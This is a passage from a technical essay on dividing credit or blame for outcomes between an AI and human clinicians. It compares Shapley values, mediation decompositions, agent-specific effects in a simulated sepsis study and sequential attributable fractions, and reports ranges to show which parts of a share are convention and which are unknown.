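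- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two games. A hospital could therefore add up monthly values to get the value for a year.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every group get the same value.

In the scan example, the equal split comes from the symmetry axiom. Compared with having neither, the mark alone raises the chance of finding the tumour by 0.05, the second look alone by 0.15, and the two together by 0.70. This game is the sum of three simpler ones: one where only the mark matters, worth 0.05; one where only the second look matters, worth 0.15; and one where both are needed, worth 0.50. The null-player and efficiency axioms give the 0.05 to the mark and the 0.15 to the second look. In the third game the two are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each of them 0.25. By linearity, each one's Shapley value is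 the sum of its shares in the three games.

Without symmetry, the 0.50 could go to the two players in other proportions. A rule that always gave 80% of the interaction to the mark would also satisfy the other three axioms. So the equal split comes from the symmetry axiom, and no detection rate could confirm or refute it.

### Three games on the scan example

Before using the formula, an analyst has to decide who the players are and what happens when one of them is left out. The scan example allows at least three reasonable games.

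In the first game, the players are the two paths by which the mark acts, the direct path and the path through the radiologist's second look. The direct path alone produces the pure direct effect, 0.15, and the human-routed path alone produces the pure indirect effect, 0.075. Together they produce the total effect, 0.475. The remaining 0.25 is the mediated interaction, which the Shapley value splits equally between the paths. The direct path therefore gets 0.275, or 58% of the total effect, and the human-routed path gets 0.20, or 42%.

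The 0.275 is halfway between the pure and total direct effects (0.15 and 0.40), and the 0.20 is halfway between the pure and total indirect effects (0.075 and 0.325). The 58% is the direct path's share, not the software's, because both paths begin with the mark.

In the second game, the players are the mark and the second look, and the analyst sets each to absent when it is left out. This is the game with gains of 0.05 for the mark alone, 0.15 for the second look alone and 0.70 for both. Each player gets its own gain plus half of the remaining 0.50, so the mark gets 0.30, or 43%, and the second look gets 0.40, or 57%. The software gets no credit for prompting the second look, because the game treats the two as separate switches.

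The third game has the same players, but when the second look is not required, the radiologist decides whether to look again. The mark alone therefore raises the rate by its total effect, 0.475, which includes the second looks it prompts. Requiring a second look at every unmarked scan raises the rate from 13% to 25%, a gain of 0.12. Together, the mark and a required second look raise it to 80%, a gain of 0.67. The interaction is now only 0.075, and the mark's Shapley value is 0.475 + 0.0375 = 0.5125, or 76% of the combined gain.

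| Players | First alone | Second alone | Together | Interaction | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, human-routed path | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 58%, 42% |
| Mark, second look (absent when left out) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 43%, 57% |
| Mark, second look (natural when left out) | 0.475 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.075 | 76%, 24% |

All three games use the same axioms and detection rates. The AI's share rises from 43% to 76% because the second game credits the radiologist with responses the mark prompted, while the third credits the mark. A software company negotiating its fee would presumably prefer the third game, and the radiologists the second.

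The difference is larger in the "both needed" case. If leaving out the second look means that it doesn't happen, neither player achieves anything alone, and each gets 50%. If leaving it out means that the radiologist responds naturally, the mark alone achieves the whole outcome, so the mark gets 100% and the second look gets 0%. Splitting the credit equally and crediting whatever prompted the response are Shapley values of different games, so the axioms give no basis for choosing between them.

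### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

The third game is close to the causal Shapley value, which Heskes and colleagues proposed to explain a model's prediction while accounting for how its inputs affect one another. The value of a group of inputs is the average prediction when someone sets those inputs and lets the others respond. An input can therefore get credit for its effects through other inputs.

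The method also splits each Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part. In the third game, a mark that joins first has a direct effect of 0.15 and an indirect effect of 0.325. If it joins after a required second look, it has a direct effect of 0.55 and no indirect effect. Averaging the two orders gives 0.35 direct and 0.1625 indirect, for a total of 0.5125.

Causal Shapley values keep all four axioms, including symmetry, but they give the mark only half of the 0.325 that it brings about by prompting second looks, because in half of the orders the second look is added before the mark. Heskes and colleagues find the same even split whenever one input acts entirely through another. They acknowledge that people may instead give most of the credit to the root cause when events follow a clear order in time.

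Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom so that the analyst can weight some orders more than others. Their "distal" version uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and their "proximate" version uses only orders in which the effects come first. They argue that if one input completely determines another, an analyst may want to credit only the first, but the symmetry axiom forbids this.

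In the third game, always adding the mark first gives the mark 0.475, which is its total effect. The second look gets 0.195, which is what the hospital would gain by requiring second looks at the 30% of marked scans that don't get one. These numbers are easier to interpret than 0.5125 and 0.1575 because each is the gain from an action the hospital could take. The mark's share is then 71%.

But putting the cause first doesn't guarantee that it gets credit for its consequences. In the second game, the same order gives the mark only 0.05, or 7%, because the game keeps the second look set to "absent" until that look is added. The analyst therefore has to choose both the game and the order.

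Restricting the order can also help when some combinations are impossible. In the example where the software drafts a letter, nobody can approve a draft that doesn't exist, so the ordinary Shapley value is undefined. It becomes defined if only the order "draft, then approval" counts. If approval is treated as absent until it is added, the draft gets 0.15 − 0.13 = 0.02 and the approval gets 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

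Frye and colleagues tried their method on a model that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before inputs such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helped predict many of the later inputs. The method attributed about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy to sex, which is substantial given that always guessing the more common income group would already be right 76% of the time.

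Giving up symmetry makes the result depend on assumptions about order, even where order has no effect. Heskes and colleagues imagine a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst then assumes that the first input precedes the second, with a causal link of zero strength between them, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

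Another difficulty is that Frye and colleagues calculate a group's value from what tends to occur together, while Heskes and colleagues calculate it from what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose obesity and sleep apnoea share a genetic cause but don't affect each other, and a model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone. Frye and colleagues' method gives obesity some credit because people with obesity have apnoea more often. Heskes and colleagues' method, causal Shapley values, gives it none because changing a person's weight would not change their apnoea in this example.

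In the scan example, a second look is evidence that there was a mark, so a calculation from observed associations can attribute the mark's effect to the second look. This doesn't matter if the mark is always added first and nothing confounds the two.

Both methods depend on causal knowledge that the data may not provide. According to the paper on the software package *shapr* (2025), which offers both, users must supply at least a partial causal order and, for causal Shapley values, state which groups of inputs are subject to confounding. A mistake in either could change the credit without changing the model's predictions.

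### Reporting the interaction as its own entry

An analyst can also avoid dividing the interaction. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives each pair of players its own entry. For explanations that go up to pairs, a single player's entry is what it achieves alone. A pair's entry is its interaction averaged over all orders. In each order, the interaction is calculated with the players that precede both members already present.

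With only two players, no other player can come before the pair, so no averaging is needed. The second game gives 0.05 for the mark, 0.15 for the second look and 0.50, or 71% of the gain, for the two jointly. The first game gives 0.15, 0.075 and 0.25, which is VanderWeele's three-way decomposition. The entries in each game add up to the joint result, but they don't give the AI a single share.

An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, also assigns a value to each pair but keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single players. In the second game, it gives the players 0.30 and 0.40 and the pair 0.50. These add up to 1.20, although there is only 0.70 to explain, because the index counts the interaction once in the players' values and again in the pair's. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the older index satisfies a different axiom in place of efficiency. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that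 this can exaggerate interactions or even give them what seems to be the wrong sign.

When three causes interact, the Shapley–Taylor index again needs a convention, this time about how large a group of causes to include. Suppose finding the tumour requires a mark, a return to the scan and recognition of the tumour. An explanation that stops at pairs gives each of the three pairs 1/3 of the outcome, while one that includes triples assigns the whole outcome to the three causes together.

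*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that an analyst can also weight the orders unequally here and still get the correct total. The entries for pairs can then depend on an assumed causal order if there are three or more players, but the order makes no difference if there are only two.

### The case for Shapley values

Much of the appeal of Shapley values is that they are complete, meaning that the contributions they assign sum to the whole change. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to explain changes in business figures. In one example, the proportion of successful requests to an online service falls from 71.43% to 66.67%, although it rises at both of the data centres that handle the requests. The overall proportion falls because the weaker centre has begun to handle far more requests. Since the contributions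 must sum to the actual fall, they have to include this shift between centres as well as the improvement at each one.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the difficult part is distributing the interaction non-arbitrarily, and that the axioms achieve this. Once an analyst has fixed the game and accepted the axioms, only one split is possible, so the analyst can't choose a convenient one for each case.

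A fixed rule also makes cases comparable. At the busier hospital, marks prompt a second look only 30% of the time. The human-routed path's share in the first game is therefore 19% there, down from 42%, and the mark's share in the third game is 57%, down from 76%. Both shares fall, as they should, because the mark now works less through the radiologist. In the second game, the mark's share is 43% at both hospitals, because the calculation leaves out how often radiologists look again. Comparisons are meaningful only if both hospitals use the same game, but informal judgements about credit would not allow even this limited comparison.

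The uniqueness of the Shapley value also holds in a broader setting. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider work that someone could have produced in several ways, such as software built on an existing library or written from scratch. They allow credit to depend on the routes not taken as well as the one used. The Shapley value of the actual route is still the only rule that satisfies the four axioms, so once the game for that route is fixed, the alternatives can't affect the credit. The analyst can still use counterfactuals to define the game, as in all three scan games.

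### Baselines, groupings and other hidden choices

The main objection to Shapley percentages is that they look like measurements but partly express a convention. A trial could check the claim that "the mark raises detection by 47.5 percentage points", but not the claim that "the AI contributed 43%". The axioms make the second claim precise once the game is specified, but someone could reject the game or the symmetry axiom without disputing any fact about the scans.

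Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of current methods for explaining individual predictions. They argue that every such method makes assumptions and that, for Shapley values, the most consequential choice is often the value function, which determines what it means for an input to be absent. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions that researchers should report with their results.

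Changing only the baseline can greatly change the AI's share. The third game compares a marked scan that gets a second look with an ordinary unmarked scan. Heskes and colleagues instead compare each prediction with the average prediction. If the hospital marks half of its scans, that average is 0.3675, and the mark's share falls from 76% to 59%. If it marks 90% of them, the share falls to 21%. The marks work as well as before, but a marked scan differs less from the average when more scans are marked.

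Heskes and colleagues defend this kind of comparison because people often explain an event by contrasting it with what normally happens. That may suit someone asking why one scan turned out differently from the rest, but it would badly mislead a manager who read the 21% as the software's benefit. The same choice of comparison arises for agents acting in sequence. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a method that can compare each action with random behaviour, a reference policy or what the agent usually does.

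Like the simple equal split, Shapley values depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. If the second look counts as two players in the second game, neither of which has any effect without the other, the mark gets only a third of the 0.50 interaction. Its value becomes 0.05 + 0.167 = 0.217, so its share falls from 43% to 31%.

Dividing the software has the opposite effect. If one company supplies the program that detects the tumour and another supplies the display that shows the mark, and each is useless without the other, their combined share is 55%. Either way of counting the players could be accurate. A hospital that counted suppliers separately but treated its radiologists as one player would give the AI more credit than a hospital that counted radiologists separately but treated the suppliers as one player.

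In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues object that Shapley values can credit a cause that probably played no part in a particular case. They imagine a bank that seldom checks women's credit records and refuses anyone it doesn't check. Alice, a woman with bad credit, is refused a loan. Her credit gets a Shapley value of 0.174 and her gender 0.107, even though the bank most likely never saw her credit record.

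Adding the credit check as a third player doesn't solve the problem. Alice's credit still ranks above her gender, and for Bob, a man who failed the check, the Shapley values don't exist. Calculating them would require the outcome for someone with good credit who failed a check that only people with bad credit can fail. The approval of an unwritten draft presents the same difficulty.

Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score that holds some variables, such as the result of the credit check, at their actual values. Alice's gender scores highest, at 0.263, compared with 0.199 for her credit. However, the analyst has to choose how to weight the possible sets of causes and fixed variables, so this method also relies on convention.

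They also criticise ordinary and causal Shapley values for giving equal credit to a cause and a mediator when the cause acts only through the mediator. They would rank the mediator higher because it acts on the outcome directly, but they admit that this ranking is a convention too. The distal version of asymmetric Shapley values would rank the cause higher, so critics who reject an equal split can still disagree about which of the two should get more credit.

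Credit that satisfies the axioms can reward the wrong behaviour. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that no rule satisfying efficiency, additivity and their version of the null-player axiom always encourages people to choose the most valuable way of working. Suppose a radiologist can either find 20 extra tumours without software, or add nothing while following software that finds 100 extra tumours. The Shapley value credits the radiologist with 20 in the first case and none in the second. If a hospital paid radiologists according to these values, they would earn more by working without the software, even though 80 fewer tumours would be found.

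## Splitting an effect between a clinician and an AI over many steps

In the scan example, the software acts once and the radiologist responds once. In intensive care, treatment takes many rounds, and each decision can change the patient's condition, the AI's next recommendation and the clinician's next response. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences of this kind, using as its main example sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends a treatment, and the patient receives it unless the clinician overrides it with another.

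The analysis starts from a single recorded case in which the treatment failed, and estimates the probability that it would have succeeded if one action had been different. The change in the probability of success, given everything the record shows about that patient, is the action's total counterfactual effect. This effect can be misleading as a judgement of the AI. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in.

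### Agent-specific effects

An agent here is anyone or anything that chooses actions, so the clinician and the AI both count. The agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that travels through chosen agents' later actions while the other agents repeat what they actually did. Its definition uses three versions of the case:

1. The alternative action replaces the actual one, and everyone responds naturally.
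2. Everything happens as it actually did.
3. The actual action stays in place. The chosen agents take the later actions they would have taken in version 1, and the other agents repeat their actions from version 2.

The effect is the outcome in version 3 minus the outcome in version 2. If the clinician is the only chosen agent, it is the clinician-specific effect.

In version 3, the clinician can respond to something that never happened. Suppose the patient's blood pressure would have dropped after the alternative treatment, and the clinician would have overridden the AI in response. In version 3 the clinician makes the same override even though the pressure never dropped. Nobody could observe this, just as nobody could observe Y(1, M(0)).

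A simpler measure would fix the AI's later recommendations at their actual values, cut the link from the first recommendation to the patient, and let the clinician respond to any influence that remains. This measure would always be zero for a clinician who ignores recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in a critical condition, even though a different first recommendation could change the patient's condition and therefore when the clinician takes over. If the link is restored, the measure can be positive even when the clinician never overrides anything, an error that Triantafyllou and colleagues found in their simulations. The agent-specific effect avoids both errors but requires a third version of events.

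### Why the obvious sum fails

An action can also affect the outcome through the patient's body, even if everyone afterwards does what they actually did. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, call this the state-specific effect. This effect and the effect through all the agents do not, in general, add up to the total effect.

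The reason is the mediated interaction again. Let A be 1 for the alternative action and 0 for the actual one, and let M stand for all the later actions of both the clinician and the AI. Then, for one patient,

Effect through all agents = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

State-specific effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

These have the same form as the pure indirect effect and the pure direct effect. In the scan example, those effects are 0.075 and 0.15, which leaves 0.25 of the 0.475 total effect unexplained.

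Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by measuring the second part in reverse. They start from the version with the alternative action, keep the later actions from that version, and switch the first action back:

Reverse state-specific effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(1))

Total counterfactual effect = effect through all agents − reverse state-specific effect

The two Y(0, M(1)) terms cancel, which leaves the total, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The reverse effect is subtracted because it runs from the alternative action back to the actual one.

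The formula is exact, but it is one of the two splits from the four-way decomposition, the pure indirect effect plus the total direct effect. It assigns the whole mediated interaction to the patient's states. An analyst could use the same algebra to reverse the agents' part instead, which would assign the interaction to the agents.

### A delivery game

The paper's first experiment shows that the obvious sum can fail badly. Two simulated actors deliver coloured objects across a grid, following instructions from a planner, a Llama 2 language model. Some squares carry a penalty, which is much smaller if the actor's object matches the square's colour. In the recorded run, the second actor picks up a pink object and takes it along a pink route. In the counterfactual, it picks up a green object, and the planner sends the actor to the green delivery point instead.

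Each route crosses four coloured squares. The average penalties in the paper's reward specification give these totals, leaving aside the delivery rewards and the small cost of each move:

| | Pink route | Green route |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying pink | −60 | −160 |
| Carrying green | −200 | −40 |

Changing both the object and the route gains 20 points. Changing only the route, which is the agents' part, loses 100, and changing only the object, which is the state's part, loses 140. Those two effects add up to −240, not the true effect of +20. The reverse state-specific effect is −160 − (−40) = −120, and subtracting it from the agents' effect gives the true effect, −100 − (−120) = 20.

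Shapley values then divide the agents' part among the agents. The value of a group of agents is the effect that passes through that group's later actions. In the delivery game, the second actor gets all of that part. The first actor gets zero because it doesn't react to the change. The planner reacts, and its new instruction sends the second actor along the green route, but it also gets zero because it can't move anything on the grid itself.

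If a clinician had to enter every order by hand, the AI's later recommendations could affect the patient only through the clinician, so the AI would score zero under this method however persuasive its recommendations were. The AI can get a nonzero score in the sepsis example only because its recommendation takes effect unless the clinician overrides it.

The split also depends on which action the analyst changes. When Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the planner's instruction to "pick up green" instead of changing the actor's pickup directly, the total effect was the same, but all of it went through the second actor's response and none through the state of the grid.

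### One failed treatment

In the paper's main case, a simulated clinician follows the AI's recommendation at step 10 and gives mechanical ventilation along with antibiotics. The treatment fails. It would have had an 82% chance of succeeding with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of ventilation. Because the treatment actually failed, the total counterfactual effect is also 0.82. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues had already used this case in a short early version of *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*.

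Of this, 0.374 (45.6%) goes through the agents and 0.446 (54.4%) through the patient's states. The paper's later discussion of blame implies how the agents' part divides:

| Route of the effect | Effect | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's later actions | 0.157 | 19.1% |
| AI's later recommendations | 0.217 | 26.5% |
| Patient's later states | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| Total | 0.820 | 100% |

If the clinician had given vasopressors, the AI would have made different recommendations afterward, and these account for 0.217 of the improved chance of success. The 26.5% figure measures the effect of these later recommendations. It is not the AI's share of the failure, because it leaves out the AI's recommendation at step 10, which the clinician followed. To measure that recommendation's effect, an analyst would have to change the AI's action at step 10 and run a new decomposition.

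The two agents' scores also don't show how much the agents interact. With two players, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their separate effects, here 0.06. The table would be the same if the separate effects were 0.217 for the AI and 0.157 for the clinician, with no interaction, or if they were 0.06 and 0, with an interaction of 0.314 that the Shapley value splits equally between them.

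Triantafyllou and colleagues use a different rule for the patient's states. They divide the 0.446 in proportion to how much uncertainty about this part of the effect would disappear if one knew how each state would have turned out. Knowing this for the state at step 13 removes almost all the uncertainty. A doctor can use this result to identify the moment that would be most informative about the counterfactual, but that may not be the moment when another treatment would have helped most.

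### 8,728 alternative actions

The larger experiment uses a sepsis simulator. Each simulated patient has four vital signs and a 20% chance of having diabetes. The eight possible treatments are combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. The clinician's program learned from the simulator's true probabilities. The AI learned from altered ones that overstate the benefit of antibiotics and understate that of vasopressors, which gives the clinician errors to correct.

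Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 600 failed treatments and tried every alternative action at every step. They kept the 8,728 alternatives with a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8. For each, they calculated the clinician-specific effect, the AI-specific effect and the joint effect through both. The two separate effects did not add up to the joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%.

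The Shapley scores added up in every case, but they do so by construction, so this is not evidence that they divide the effect correctly. The experiment does show that the interaction between the clinician and the AI can be large, at least in this simulator. When it is large, the Shapley value's equal split of the interaction can matter as much as anything the agents do separately.

A single trust parameter sets how often the clinician accepts the AI's recommendations. As trust rises, the clinician's score falls and the AI's grows. At full trust, the clinician gets zero and the AI gets the entire agents' part, because a clinician who never overrides the AI has no later actions that could have been different. This makes sense as a description of who is steering the treatment, but it would be a perverse measure of responsibility, since a clinician could reduce their score to zero by approving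 every recommendation without reading it.

The 2024 experiment had a similar design and also shows that the total effect can be misleading. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's actions with a total effect above 0.8 had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. An auditor who looked only at total effects might conclude that the AI should have recommended something else, even though much of the benefit of that change would have come from how the clinician responded.

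These results don't show how real clinicians behave. The trust parameter is the same in every patient state, so the simulated clinician is as likely to override a good recommendation for a stable patient as a dangerous one for a dying patient. The experiment also covers only failed treatments that had a highly effective alternative, and the shares could differ for smaller mistakes. In the 2024 experiment, whose set-up the later one closely follows, "success" meant only that the patient would not have died at the moment when they actually did, though they might still have died a round later.

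### How much of the patient's luck carries over

To say what would have happened to this patient under another treatment, an analyst has to decide how much of the patient's luck would have stayed the same. Even perfect knowledge of the simulator's probabilities doesn't settle this. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible results of each step have a fixed order, one hidden draw determines which result occurs, and, under any given treatment, a higher draw never gives a result lower in the order.

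Suppose patients on ventilation get worse 50% of the time, stay stable 30% of the time and improve 20% of the time. On vasopressors the figures are 20%, 30% and 50%. A patient on ventilation got worse, and we want to know what would have happened to that same patient on vasopressors.

| Assumed order of results | Worse | Stable | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, stable, better | 40% | 60% | 0% |
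| Stable, worse, better | 40% | 0% | 60% |

With the first order, the hidden draw must have been in the lowest 50%. The lowest 20% of draws give "worse" on vasopressors too, and the next 30% give "stable", so the patient had no chance of improving. With the second order, the draw was between 30% and 80%, and the same reasoning gives a 60% chance of improving. Both orders fit all the probabilities. If the analyst assumes nothing about luck, the chance of improving could be anything from 0% to 100%.

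The first order is more natural here. But a real patient's state combines heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and there is no obvious way to put all the combinations in a single order.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the assumption in a small game whose true causal model they knew, and found that a wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate. They don't know the true model for the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of orders. The average results led to similar conclusions, including the pattern with trust, which is reassuring. But the 82% in a single case could still be quite sensitive to the order, since it isn't averaged over patients in a way that would let errors cancel.

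An alternative is to report a range. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calculates bounds that cover many causal models compatible with the same data. Earlier bounds of this kind were calculated without extra assumptions and were often useless, sometimes running from 0 to 1. Loose bounds at each step also compound quickly over a long treatment, so the paper adds two assumptions to narrow them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, which a hospital would have to estimate from its records. The 2025 decomposition paper suggests that its method could use bounds instead of single numbers. The 54.4% would then become a range, possibly a wide one.

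### Failures in teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about groups of language models that work together. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of these systems, treats agent-specific effects and the later decomposition as theoretical groundwork for finding out which agent caused a failure. Other work applies causal methods to logs from real runs.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step of a recorded run and runs all the later steps afresh. An early step that has nothing to do with the failure can then seem important, because rerunning the later steps gives the decisive one another chance to go right. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this problem by reusing the random factors from the recorded case.

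The method also has trouble with the "both needed" case, in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The two single-step effects then add up to about 2 if the analyst holds the other step at its bad value, and to about 0 if the analyst resamples it. *Causal Agent Replay* handles this case with Shapley values, which give each step 0.5 by the symmetry axiom.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also divides responsibility by Shapley value, then lets agents consider their share when choosing how to act. It shows how to compute stable combinations of strategies in which each agent trades off responsibility against reward. When agents make this tradeoff, the rule for dividing responsibility changes how they act, so a poorly chosen rule would have harmful practical effects.

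### From a share of the effect to a share of the blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose using their decomposition to refine judgements of blame. In the sepsis case, they suggest that one might expect the clinician to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how the AI would respond later, especially if the clinician had never worked with the AI's current version. Subtracting the AI's 26.5% leaves the clinician with 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it.

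The 73.5% figure is much less reliable than it looks, though the idea behind it seems right. It is unfair to blame people for consequences they couldn't foresee, and it helps to know which consequences came about through someone else's decisions.

The clinician's blame depends on every convention in the decomposition. The patient's 54.4%, all of which counts against the clinician, includes the mediated interaction. Under the other split, part of that interaction could move to the AI's later responses, which would change the clinician's blame even though the case was the same. The figure also depends on the Shapley value's equal division of the interaction between the two agents.

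The 82% also relies on hindsight, because it is based on the whole record, including how the patient responded after step 10. The clinician didn't have that information when deciding at step 10. Ventilation might have been the better choice on the evidence available then, in which case it's hard to see why the clinician should get any blame, let alone 73.5% of it. If the clinician had good reason to rely on the AI's recommendation at step 10, that should presumably count too, but the calculation doesn't include it.

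In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) try to deal with knowledge more directly. They argue that existing methods, including those based on Shapley values, tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed more to the outcome. Their framework uses counterfactuals to account for what each agent should have been expected to know. This makes the standard of knowledge explicit, though someone still has to set it.

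Ordinary judgements of blame don't simply follow causal contribution either. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI as more of a cause than the human, at 73 to 60 on average, but their average blame ratings of 65 and 62 did not differ significantly. The ratings varied a lot between versions of the scenario, so the averages may hide larger gaps in both directions. Triantafyllou and colleagues themselves warned in 2024 that anyone using agent-specific effects in practice should first check that the results agree with human intuitions and norms, above all in fields like healthcare.

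## Reporting components and ranges instead of one share

The clinician's 73.5% share of the blame in the sepsis case depended partly on conventions, such as dividing the interaction equally, and partly on facts that nobody could observe, such as how much of the patient's luck would have carried over. An analyst can report each kind of doubt as a range. The range for conventions contains every share that a defensible rule gives when all the effects are known, and the range for unobserved facts contains every value of an effect that the data allow.

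New evidence can narrow only the range over ignorance, because the choice of a rule doesn't depend on the detection rates.

### The range over orderings

To get a range over conventions, an analyst can calculate the mark's share for every order of adding the causes, then report the smallest and the largest. With the mark and the second look as the players, the two Shapley games give these results:

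| If the second look is left out | Mark added first | Mark added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | 0.05 of 0.70 (7%) | 0.55 of 0.70 (79%) | 43% |
| The radiologist decides | 0.475 of 0.67 (71%) | 0.55 of 0.67 (82%) | 76% |

Any weighting of the two orders gives a share within the range, and the Shapley value is the midpoint. The width of each range is the interaction divided by the combined gain, which is about 71 percentage points in the first row and 11 in the second. The wider the range, the more the share depends on the convention chosen. If the mark and the second look didn't interact, both orders would give the same share.

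A narrow range can still mislead. The range in the second row is narrow because its game credits the mark with the second looks it prompts, and someone could reject that choice. In the "both needed" case, the mark's share can be anything from 0% to 100% under the first game but is exactly 100% under the second. An analyst therefore has to state which game was used along with the range.

With three or more causes, a cause's smallest or largest share can come from an order that puts it in the middle, so checking only first and last place isn't enough. What a cause adds depends only on which others come before it, not on their order, so with ten causes the analyst needs to check 512 combinations for each cause instead of all 3,628,800 orders.

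### Sequential attributable fractions

Epidemiologists faced this problem when they tried to work out how much disease each risk factor causes. The attributable fraction of a risk factor is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to it. The fractions for different factors can add up to more than 100%, as the losses did in the scan example.

In 1995 Eide and Gefeller proposed removing a disease's risk factors one at a time and recording how much further each removal reduces the disease. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) repeats one of their examples. Smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and occupational dust together for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust is assigned the remaining 10.0%.

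Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, give these fractions a causal definition. If S is the set of factors already removed, the sequential attributable fraction of factor j is

SAF(j | S) = [P(Y = 1 without S) − P(Y = 1 without S and j)] / P(Y = 1)

The order in which the components are removed changes their individual fractions but not the sum. Suppose a hospital marks every scan and requires a second look, and with both in place radiologists find 80% of tumours. Removing the mark first lowers detection by 55 percentage points, so the mark's fraction of the tumours found is 0.55/0.80, or 69%, and the second look's is 19%. Removing the second look first makes its fraction 81% and the mark's 6%. Both pairs add up to 87.5% before rounding. Radiologists would find the other 12.5% without either the mark or the second look.

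Ferguson and colleagues give two reasons why the order of removing factors matters. Removing one factor may prevent some of the cases that the next would have caused, and it may also make the next factor less common, as a better diet can lower blood pressure. Most earlier calculations allowed for only the first reason. The two rows of the scan table differ in a similar way, since removing the marks also reduces second looks if radiologists decide for themselves whether to take them.

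The choice can matter in real data too. Ferguson and colleagues analysed ten risk factors for ischaemic stroke in a 32-country study. Averaged over orders, physical inactivity accounted for 19.5% of strokes when their model let inactivity affect later factors such as blood pressure, and 16.5% when it included only direct effects. The total for all ten factors was 88.6% either way. Ferguson and colleagues caution that their causal model is a rough approximation at best, and that some people may have changed their habits because they were already ill.

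Eide and Gefeller also proposed averaging over all orders, which is the same calculation as the Shapley value. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* recommends the average because the choice of order seems arbitrary. Averaging produces one number, but giving every order equal weight is another convention. A reader who sees only the average also can't tell whether the orders agree. The mark's 43% could come from a range of 7% to 79%, or from two causes that don't interact.

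To choose a single order, they suggested starting with the factor that has the largest fraction by itself. In the first scan game, this means removing the second look first, because the loss is 0.65 without it and 0.55 without the mark. The second look then gets 93% of the combined gain and the mark gets 7%, even though the two losses are similar.

Sometimes, though, a plan fixes the order. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* notes that sequential fractions may be useful when health programmes introduce their measures step by step. If a hospital will introduce marks this year and require second looks next year, it should expect a gain of 0.475 from the first step and 0.195 from the second, and it doesn't need a range that covers other orders.

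### Bounds without cross-world independence

When the data don't determine the value of a defined effect, the analyst needs to report a range that reflects this ignorance. For example, the pure direct effect depends on Y(1, M(0)), the result on a marked scan if the radiologist looked again only where they would have without the mark. Assuming cross-world independence gives the effect a single value. Without that assumption, the analyst can still calculate bounds, provided no unmeasured factor confounds the relationship between the second look and the outcome, with or without the mark.

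Y(1, M(0)) equals 1 in two kinds of case:

- The radiologist would not look again without a mark (80% of scans), and would find the tumour in a marked scan without a second look (15%).
- The radiologist would look again without a mark (20%), and would find the tumour in a marked scan with a second look (80%).

The hospital knows all four percentages but not how much each pair overlaps. An overlap can't be larger than the smaller group. Its minimum is the amount by which the two percentages add up to more than 100%, or zero if they don't. The first overlap is therefore between 0% and 15%, and the second between 0% and 20%.

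Adding the two puts the mean of Y(1, M(0)) between 0 and 0.35. Subtracting 0.13, the detection rate without marks, gives the earlier bounds of −0.13 and 0.22 on the pure direct effect. The total indirect effect is the rest of the total effect of 0.475, so its share is between 54% and 127%. The share exceeds 100% when the direct effect is negative.

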